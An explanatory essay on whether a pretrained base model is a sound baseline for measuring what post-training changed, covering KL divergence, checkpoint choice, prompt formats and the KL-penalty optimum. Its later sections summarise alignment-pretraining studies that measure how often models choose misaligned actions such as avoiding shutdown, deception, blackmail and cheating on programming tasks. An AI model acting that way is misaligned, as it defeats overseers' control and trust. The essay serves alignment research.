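# Should the pretrained model be the reference point for what alignment changed?

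## The question, the terms and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build the model in two phases. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its next-token predictions on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Researchers call the resulting network a base model. During post-training, the developer trains the network further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers loosely call the result an aligned model, whether or not it behaves well.

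To judge what post-training did, we need something to compare the aligned model with, and the base model is the obvious candidate. How useful the comparison is depends on what kind of change post-training makes. If it makes a small edit, the base model is a good guide to what the aligned model knows, can do and might revert to. If it produces a new policy that merely starts from the base model's weights, someone could study the base model closely and still miss what matters most about the aligned model.

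### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, events of the year and fragments of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but they belong to different kinds of document.

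Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example conversations, wraps each turn in markers that show who is speaking, and trains the model to predict the assistant's turns, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. The objective normally excludes the user's turns, so the model learns to produce replies rather than queries.

Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses those choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model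 directly on the compared pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop of generating, scoring and adjusting but replaces the reward model with a checker, such as a test suite for code or the known answer to a mathematics problem.

SFT examples come from outside the model, so training on them can raise the probability of responses that the model would almost never have produced. Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model itself generates, so it cannot reward a response that never appears in the samples.

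The order of the stages is a convention, and Lambert traces how developers have departed from it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples and then RLHF. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, started with SFT on reasoning samples, went through large-scale RLVR, returned to SFT on about 800,000 samples and finished with a mixed round of reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists for different domains and then distilling them into one model. The difference between a base model and its aligned descendant therefore combines many kinds of changes, and comparing only those two models cannot show which stage produced which change.

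### Policies, KL divergence and features

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy, written π(y | x), is the probability of response y given prompt x. It equals the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Calling a model a policy doesn't imply that it has goals or plans. Base models and aligned models are both policies in this sense, and they can be compared because, for any prompt, each gives a distribution over the same set of possible responses.

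The standard measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and a reference policy Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂ [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all responses y. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give nats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "What is the capital of France?" had only three possible continuations.

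| Continuation | Base model (Q) | Aligned model (P) | P · log₂(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Another quiz question | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.28 |
| A remark about travel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.32 bits, or 0.91 nats. This means that a response drawn from the aligned model is, on geometric average, about 2.5 times as probable under the aligned model as under the base model. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 1.57 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

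When the new policy is the first argument, the measure rises sharply if that policy puts probability on responses to which the reference gave almost none. Suppose the base model had given the travel remark a probability of 0.0001 and the quiz question the rest. The total would then rise from 1.32 to about 2.30 bits, even though the aligned model had not changed. Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers sample responses from the new policy and average log P(y) − log Q(y). The result depends on the prompts they chose.

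KL divergence compares only outputs, and two models can produce similar outputs by different computations. To study those computations, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as sarcasm or secrecy. The further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features. Researchers can then ask whether post-training gave the model new concepts or only changed when existing ones become active.

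### The edit view and the new-policy view

On the edit view, post-training reweights or selects what the base model already does. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early and much-cited version of this view, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when talking with users. They drew the testable corollary that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

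The hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that its supporters have offered three rather different arguments for it: that a few examples suffice, that training need change only a few parameters, and that a good prompt can work with no training at all. The paper defines the complexity of a task at a given level of performance as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough once it has access to the pretrained weights. This version is much clearer, but it makes a slightly different claim. A short program can change behavior a lot (an instruction to refuse every request would be very short), so the fact that a short program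 is enough doesn't by itself show that the adapted model behaves much like the base model.

Other versions of the edit view drop the emphasis on style. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which limits how much speed a team can find over the season. He calls this the elicitation theory, but he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, arguing that reinforcement learning can draw long chains of reasoning out of a base model and that this is hardly a matter of format. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes post-training as selection among skills already latent in the pretrained model. The strictest version, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), treats fine-tuning as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. On this view, a base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about what sort of author produced a text. Each training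 example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others, and the fine-tuned model continues to predict text under the revised weights. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, but they hold a similar view, that post-training mainly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate.

The new-policy view has no comparable founding statement, but its central argument is about what reinforcement learning rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a trained model as a collection of cognitive patterns that gain or lose influence depending on whether the behavior they cause earns reward. Pretraining supplies a prior over those patterns, much as in Bayesian inference, and this prior still shapes current models substantially. But the more optimization a developer applies, the less imitation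 of pretraining text should matter. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives a simpler version of the argument, using a model that has learned to predict the rude Larry, the polite Bob and the clever, honest Alice. Light training may only favor Alice over Larry, but heavy training favors whatever scores well, which might not resemble any of the three.

The argument becomes more pressing as post-training scales up. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random weights have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behavior can arise without a pretrained character. They expect that a massive increase in post-training would make models less like their bases. Lambert estimates that R1's reinforcement learning used only about 5% as much compute as pretraining its base model, but he describes a steep rise since, and he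 thinks the elicitation theory will probably hold only for lighter post-training recipes. *RL creates split personas* takes a position in between. It argues that post-training strengthens an assistant character, but that further reinforcement learning makes the character depend on context, so the same model can look like a mild edit of its base in conversation but not in a difficult coding task.

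Read literally, both views are trivially true. A language model of the usual design gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so any aligned model is a reweighting of its base, and any change to the weights that alters the outputs yields a new policy. The disagreement is over which description is useful, and it is sharpest where the base model's probabilities are very small. If a solution needs three unusual steps, and the base model would take each one time in a hundred, it would write the whole solution once in a million attempts. If training then rewards partial progress and raises the chance of each step to one in two, the full solution appears once in eight attempts. Someone who holds the edit view can say that every step was there already, while someone who holds the new-policy view can say that nobody would ever have seen the base model write the full solution. *Demystifying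 Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) both report that the field is divided.

### An anchor, a baseline and an explanation

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "reference point", which covers three different jobs.

An anchor is a model that developers try to keep the trained model close to. In reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, so that the pursuit of reward doesn't damage the model's other behavior. According to Lambert, that reference is most often the instruction-tuned model produced by SFT, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. An anchor should be a model worth resembling, and the base model would pull the assistant in the example above back towards quiz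 questions.

An evaluator subtracts the baseline's results from the aligned model's, so the baseline should differ from the aligned model only by the training under study. The base model meets this requirement for measuring the total effect of post-training, but the SFT checkpoint is the right baseline for measuring the effect of RLHF alone. The size of a measured difference does not show its importance. If a base model opens its reply with "Certainly!" once in a thousand times and the aligned model always does, that habit adds about 10 bits per response to the divergence between them. If the rate at which a model complies with a dangerous request rises from 1% to 2%, the harm doubles, but the divergence over whether to comply or refuse is only about 0.006 bits.

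An explanation is a causal claim, for instance that an aligned model flatters its users because the base model learned flattery from human writing. Suppose flattery appears in 20% of the base model's answers and 60% of the aligned model's. Post-training may have made an inherited mechanism run more often, built a new one beside it, or weakened something that had suppressed it, and any of these could produce the same two percentages. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) starts from the problem that overall rates of a behavior do not show whether training removed a mechanism, created one or changed the use of an inherited one. Finding out requires examining the model's internals or intervening on them.

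The base model may do one of these jobs well and another badly. An aligned model can be many bits away from its base even though its manner still comes from characters in the pretraining text. The base model would then be a poor anchor but a good explanation. An aligned model can also be close to its base on ordinary prompts but have one dangerous habit that comes entirely from reinforcement learning.

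### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about evidence that researchers can collect. These expectations are tendencies, not strict deductions. The rows of the table need not agree, because a change that can be stored in few parameters may still transform the outputs. "Bad data" means a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples, such as insecure code.

| Evidence | If post-training is an edit | If post-training makes a new policy |
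|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Differences gather in format and tone; a good prompt or repeated sampling recovers most aligned responses from the base model | Differences run through the content; some aligned responses stay out of practical reach of the base model |
| Weights | The change is compact and easy to reverse | The change takes a lot of information to describe, and attempts to reverse it do not restore the base model |
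| Representations | The same features remain, active in different circumstances | Features with no counterpart in the base model do important work |
| Fine-tuning on bad data | Broad misbehavior follows characters or tendencies already present in the base model | Broad misbehavior depends mainly on what post-training built |
| Long reinforcement learning | Correct answers come more reliably, but the base model also finds them given enough attempts | The model solves problems that the base model practically never solves, by strategies foreign to pretraining text |

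## Deciding which checkpoint counts as the pretrained model

Real training runs have no clean break between pretraining and post-training, so "the base model", which has so far meant one network, could be any of several. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and they change the data several times before training the model to act as an assistant. An evaluator has to pick one checkpoint as the baseline, and the choice can change the size of the measured effect and sometimes its direction.

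### The chain of checkpoints

Few developers publish enough to show the whole sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute released the data and checkpoints for every stage. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers and code. Midtraining then continues next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage, on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, teaches the model to handle long documents. The institute uses the name Olmo 3 Base only for the model that results from all three stages.

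Post-training starts from there and branches. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses these checkpoints, lists the ones for the 7B assistant in order: the base, a checkpoint after SFT, one after direct preference optimization, and the finished Instruct model, which was also trained with RLVR. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator measured how often each checkpoint refuses a set of dangerous requests, and the finished model refuses 75% of them.

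| Reference checkpoint | Refusal rate | Gap to the finished model | Training that the gap covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2% | +73 points | Midtraining, long documents, all post-training |
| Released base | 12% | +63 points | All post-training |
| After SFT | 70% | +5 points | Preference training and RLVR |
| After preference training | 80% | −5 points | RLVR |

Every gap in the table is correct, but the effect of alignment could look enormous, slight or harmful depending on which gap is reported. Changes in a rate from stage to stage add up to the total change, but KL divergences generally don't, so summing the divergences between successive checkpoints doesn't reliably give the divergence between the first and last.

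The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is the closest in the chain to a pure predictor of existing text, so it is the fairest place to check a claim that a behavior came from that text. It is a poor baseline for post-training, because the differences between it and the post-trained model also reflect training on extra mathematics, code and longer documents. For the 32B model, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models, so the next checkpoint doesn't lie on a single continuous run.

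Starting from the released base removes those extras and leaves everything the developer calls post-training. This comparison can't show where the base model's behavior came from. If the 12% in the table were due to refusals in the midtraining data, we would attribute that 12% to pretraining without noticing the mistake.

A comparison from the SFT checkpoint, the usual anchor for KL penalties, misses what the model learned from the example conversations, which may include the habit of answering at all. A comparison from the preference-trained checkpoint covers only the changes made by RLVR. Both comparisons measure the effect of later training on a model already shaped by the earlier stages. The same RLVR run might have a quite different effect on a model that had skipped SFT.

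Olmo 3 allows a partial check on that last point. Besides Instruct, the institute trained a reasoning model called Think and several RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base into reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues removed anything from the RL-Zero training data that overlapped with pretraining or midtraining, to make gains less likely to reflect remembered answers. All three branches share one base, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how different kinds of post-training draw on that base.

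Most model families release fewer checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used model from Alibaba, has no released base model. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, the chains of checkpoints for the OLMo models begin with a pretrained network, while those for the institute's Tülu models begin with the SFT checkpoint. A study that pooled both and called the first checkpoint in each chain "the base" would mix two comparisons. The same paper identifies every checkpoint by a hash of its files, which is sensible because a developer can replace the weights behind a public name.

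### What a released base model has already learned from

The word "midtraining" is recent, and its boundary is a matter of convention. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (January 2025) introduced a specialised data mix for OLMo 2 and placed it in the "annealing phase of pretraining", the final period when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, falls towards zero. By December the same institute was describing the successor to that mix, used for Olmo 3, as a separate stage. Someone who went by the names alone would conclude that OLMo 2's pretraining included the specialised data and that Olmo 3's did not.

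A checkpoint's training data matters more than its name. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and thinking traces (written-out chains of reasoning) into the midtraining mix "to lay groundwork for post-training". They also judged candidate mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. Olmo 3 Base has therefore already trained on the kinds of text used in SFT.

They kept such material out of the main pretraining stage because there wasn't enough of it to matter at that scale, and because structured tasks had an outsized effect on benchmark scores, which would have made it hard to judge other data. The second reason should worry anyone who uses the released base model as a baseline. If a little question-and-answer text can change a benchmark score substantially, part of what looks like raw ability in the base model may be familiarity with the test format.

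Even the earlier stage favours chat-like text. To decide which web pages to keep and repeat, the team trained a classifier to recognise good text. Its positive examples came from OpenHermes, a set of instructions with answers; ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations; and two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Pages that resembled these sources scored higher, and the team repeated them more often. During development, the team also tracked how well candidate models predicted difficult words in UltraChat and WildChat. The web crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it presumably contains a lot of text by and about assistants.

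There is little reason to think this practice is rare, though few developers document it as Olmo 3's did. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, observe that laboratories already spend heavily on generating synthetic text at the scale of pretraining. They also describe SafeLM, a research model whose pretraining data includes refusals and moral instruction. A base model of that kind may decline a harmful request before any post-training. For most open-weight models, nobody outside the developer can check what the training data included, because it isn't public. Ettinger and colleagues list one consequence that researchers have run into: when midtraining data included the evaluation itself, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised scores as effectively as reinforcement learning with real ones.

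This bears on the edit view. Suppose a released base model solves a hard problem by careful reasoning once in fifty attempts, and its reasoning-trained descendant does so every time. We can conclude that post-training drew out an ability learned from human writing only if midtraining didn't include thinking traces from another reasoning model. If it did, the base model learned the ability from something much closer to post-training data, and the change happened at an earlier stage. Testing the checkpoint from the end of pretraining would show where the ability came from, but for most models that checkpoint isn't available.

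### The prompt format problem

After choosing a checkpoint, the evaluator still faces the difficulty of asking both models the same question. A deployed assistant receives its input inside a chat template, the set of turn markers it learned during SFT. Many of these markers are special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for the purpose, and a base model may have had little or no training on them. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, the ordinary base models had no entry for the token that opens the assistant's text, so the team had to enlarge the vocabulary before SFT.

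Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, had this problem with Qwen3-1.7B. They wanted to know why the assistant version so often brings up the philosophy of mind when asked what fascinates it. Given the same chat-formatted prompts, Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish. Taken at face value, that result would mean that post-training had created the whole habit. They therefore gave the base model plain prompts that began with an instruction to answer the following question, and drew 50 responses to each.

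The results changed when the base model received plain prompts. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's responses and 35% of the assistant's, and "understanding" in 16% and 34%. "Philosophy" rose from below the 9% noise floor to 34%. This looks like the amplification of an existing tendency, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cautiously read it that way. So the same two networks seem to support the new-policy view under one prompt format and the edit view under another. Even the better comparison is uncertain, as they acknowledge, because the base model answered plain prompts while the assistant answered chat-formatted ones. They mention a cleaner test, using a few example exchanges in a matched format, but did not run it.

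Format can also distort comparisons between aligned models. Minder and colleagues trained some of their finished models further on chemistry lessons, then gave them a multiple-choice test of values. The models had partly lost the ability to answer with a single letter. In one model, the total probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 because it now tended to begin a sentence instead. When the researchers supplied the opening words of such a sentence and let the model finish it, its score rose from 40.1% to about 56%. Roughly 15 points of the apparent damage to its values therefore came from the question's format. Ettinger and colleagues point to a similar finding in work on reinforcement learning, where correcting the prompt template sometimes improved scores more than the training did.

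The simplest remedy is to give both models the same plain prompts. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can skip generation and measure the probability each model gives each option, averaging over different orders of the options. The order needs attention because Minder and colleagues found that their small assistants chose whichever letter came first about 95% of the time.

For open-ended questions, a few-shot dialogue works better. Minder and colleagues used five short exchanges between a "User" and an "Assistant" on neutral facts, such as the capital of France and the product of 12 and 8, followed by the real question. A model can infer from the pattern that a reply should come next, without special tokens, and a stopping rule keeps it from writing the user's next turn. Such a dialogue isn't quite neutral either, because five courteous, correct answers also give the model evidence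 about what sort of speaker the "Assistant" is. The evaluator should therefore try several sets of examples.

But matching the format means testing the aligned model outside the format it was trained for. Minder and colleagues wrote their dialogue as a stress test for finished assistants. Without the chat template, refusals of harmful requests broke down in every model they tried, while scores on questions about values barely changed. An evaluator who used only plain prompts would conclude that refusal training had achieved very little. It is safer to test the base model with the few-shot dialogue and the aligned model with both the dialogue and its chat template. Comparing the two models on the dialogue then shows what changed apart from the template, and comparing the aligned model's two scores shows how much of its behavior depends on the template.

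### Changing the base while holding post-training fixed

Subtracting a baseline assumes that post-training would have much the same effect from any reasonable starting point. Researchers can test this by training several base models on different data, giving them identical post-training and comparing the resulting assistants.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained it on 50 billion. One model used ordinary web text, and another used a filtered version with most discussion of AI removed. Two more added synthetic documents, such as news articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave each model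 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would bring some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. They had built the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the documents were built on | Held-back questions |
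|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training, on 270,000 pairs. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the assistant whose base was trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose base was also trained on text about aligned AI. When each assistant is compared with its own base, post-training appears to have removed 11 points of misalignment in the first case and none in the second, although the procedure was identical. The comparison is rough because the system prompt also has an effect, but it shows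 that a before-and-after difference is a poor description of post-training alone.

The ranking of the base models also changed after post-training. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI was the worst before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. A base model's score therefore doesn't reliably predict its score after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to find and suppress.

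The experiment also bears on which checkpoint to choose. In further runs, the team added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base training. The resulting assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Most of the benefit came from a brief late stage that an evaluator could count as part of either base training or alignment.

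The exact figures warrant some caution because choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and each condition had only one training run. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking, so post-training could close the gap only indirectly. This mismatch makes the gap's persistence less surprising, but it is also fairly realistic, since no developer's safety data covers everything.

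### When the base model shows almost nothing

A careful evaluator could have found the difference in Tice and colleagues' base models. Minder and colleagues report a case in which that would have been nearly impossible. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In one version, they inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about a tenth of the documents. Each comment is a first-person reflection on the preceding text in light of a written constitution with 35 articles, and a special token marks where it begins. The aim is to develop a character with definite values during pretraining and attach the assistant to it later.

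Every model then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations whose replies also expressed the constitution's values. The researchers tested the models with 678 multiple-choice questions, each with one option that follows the constitution and three that break it. They also gave the models moral dilemmas that neither stage of training had targeted, and counted how often each model picked an action that an annotator had marked as risky.

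| Test | Ordinary base | Base with reflections | Gap before SFT | Gap after the same SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the constitution | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 points | 11.5 points (55.2% against 66.7%) |
| Risky choices in dilemmas | – | – | 2.8 points fewer | 18.2 points fewer |

The first gap amounts to about 19 questions out of 678. Its p-value is 0.23, which means that a difference at least that large would turn up nearly a quarter of the time if the two models were equally good. An auditor with only the base models would reasonably have reported no detectable difference in how well they followed the constitution. Yet SFT seemed to add 5.9 points to one and 14.6 to the other. The extra 8.7 points belong to neither stage alone: they appear only when the reflections and the SFT come together. (The absolute scores before and after SFT aren't strictly comparable, because the base models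 saw plain text and the assistants a chat template. But the change of format was the same for both models.)

A further experiment counts against the objection that SFT alone created the difference and the reflections only made the model easier to train. The researchers removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the SFT data, then asked questions that called for that article. The ordinary model never cited it, while the model with reflections cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five such articles. The model with reflections could only have learned of those articles in pretraining, so SFT must have connected the assistant to what the model had already learned.

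The connection needs suitable post-training. When the team kept the same SFT prompts but used the original replies from public datasets, the special advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. Timing also mattered, since adding the reflections only in the last stage of pretraining helped the models resist attempts to talk them into harmful answers but had little effect on the dilemmas. At a smaller scale (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), even reflections from the start improved scores on the dilemmas by only 2.2 points.

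The near-tie between the base models may be due as much to the test as to the models. During pretraining, every reflection followed the special token, and plain-text questions would not have supplied that cue. A base model can have a tendency that appears only in the right context, and the evaluator may not know which context to try. Such dependence on context would also explain the contrast with Tice and colleagues, whose documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test. Either way, similar behavior in two base models doesn't establish that they are interchangeable starting points.

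Anthropic has tried a related method called Model Spec Midtraining, which trains a model to understand its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, this "shapes and improves" how the model generalizes from later alignment training. The claimed benefit is again in how the model responds to post-training, so a test of the midtrained checkpoint alone could easily miss it.

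### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

These results come from small models, and from post-training without the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers now use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak and colleagues (March 2026), describes a test closer to current practice. The team started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and the third on neither set. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or reinforced the effect of the documents.

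On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the held-back textbook questions. They were inconsistent on a broader set of chat tests, which covered deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. On all but two of those tests, the model trained on text about aligned AI and the one trained on text about misaligned AI scored about the same. Training on text about aligned AI helped in the blackmail scenario, but the model trained on text about misaligned AI did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

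The averages for all three were statistically indistinguishable on tests where the model acts as an agent, such as programming tasks that it can only pass by cheating. Alignment scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI concludes that, except in situations very similar to those in the documents, further reinforcement learning mattered more than what the model had read beforehand.

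| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added text | Documents about AI behavior, about 5.5 billion tokens | First-person reflections, about 2.7 billion tokens | Documents about AI behavior, 340 million tokens |
| Where it went | Throughout, or only near the end | Throughout, or only near the end | After pretraining |
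| Post-training | SFT and preference training | SFT that expressed the same values | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, no safety data |
| Widest tests | Two-option scenarios | Moral dilemmas, attempts to elicit harmful answers | Chat and agent tests |

The raw quantity of text can't fully explain OpenAI's result, though the company raises the possibility that it used too little. Tice and colleagues obtained a large effect from about 500 million synthetic tokens at the very end of base training, which isn't much more than OpenAI's 340 million. The proportion of these documents in the training data may matter. Tice and colleagues' models had been trained on only 550 billion tokens before that, and OpenAI's model had probably been trained on far more, though OpenAI doesn't disclose the figure. To rule this explanation out, a developer would have to increase the amount of document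 text in proportion to the rest of the data.

Post-training seems to be the more important difference. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and mostly tested their models on questions like those behind the documents. OpenAI also found an effect on such questions, even after reasoning training, so the two results disagree less than they first appear to. The documents changed the model's choices in written scenarios about AI, but OpenAI found no sign that this carried over to how the model acted when it had a task to carry out. Tice and colleagues didn't test behavior on tasks, because their models weren't capable enough.

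OpenAI's result is also roughly what one would expect from Minder and colleagues' findings. They saw little change on unfamiliar dilemmas when the added text came late, or when post-training did not express the same values, and both conditions held in OpenAI's experiment. They also found that SFT on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all their models, though the models with early reflections kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples reversed most of the loss. OpenAI's long training on mathematics and code contained nothing comparable to safety examples, so nothing reinforced whatever the documents had taught. A commercial assistant would have had safety training at this point, which might have revived the documents' effect or made it irrelevant.

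The small experiments give an evaluator enough evidence to reject the assumption that the base model is neutral. Two models can have different values after identical post-training because of text that made up 1% or less of their earlier training data, and tests of the base models may do little to predict this. OpenAI's experiment limits how far this conclusion applies. After a great deal of reinforcement learning, the material about AI in a model's earlier training data is a weak guide to how the model will behave as an agent. Nobody has yet combined early insertion, matching post-training and heavy reinforcement learning in one run, and Minder and colleagues list whether their method survives reinforcement learning as an open problem.

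## Anchoring training to a reference model with a KL penalty

OpenAI's experiment suggests that a long run of reinforcement learning can outweigh the effect of the text a model was trained on beforehand. Developers often restrain such training with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model. The most precise argument for the edit view comes from the mathematics of this penalty, because the ideal result of such training is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. The argument proves less than it seems to, and the reference model is often not the pretrained one.

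### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, let r(x, y) be the reward for response y, π_ref the reference model and π the policy in training. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses sampled from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The divergence is also an average over the policy's own responses, so the two terms combine:

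J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Lambert derives the optimum by introducing a third distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the reward and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

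Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that the rewards must have an upper bound and the reference must give nonzero probability to every response the policy uses. Standard language models meet the second condition automatically.

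Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
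| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.02 nats |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.92 nats |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 4.60 nats |

Most people would call the result an edit of the reference model when β is 2. At 0.1, the policy almost always gives a response that the reference gave once in a hundred times, so "new policy" seems a better description. The same formula produces both results, and it uses the reward and β only as a ratio. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, and a published value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

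The divergence in the last row is close to the logarithm of 100 because a policy that always gives one particular response has a divergence of log(1/p) nats from a reference that gives that response with probability p. If the reference gives the response once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

### Reading the penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty would be needed even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. The model would then lose the variety people want, for example by writing the same story every time. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which plain reward maximisation made the outputs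 less fluent and less varied.

The KL penalty gives the optimum the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In the example with β at 0.5, the reference model makes the first response 90 times as likely as the third. The rewards multiply the odds of the third by e⁴, or about 55, so the posterior odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the first. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the policy closest to the posterior among those the network can represent.

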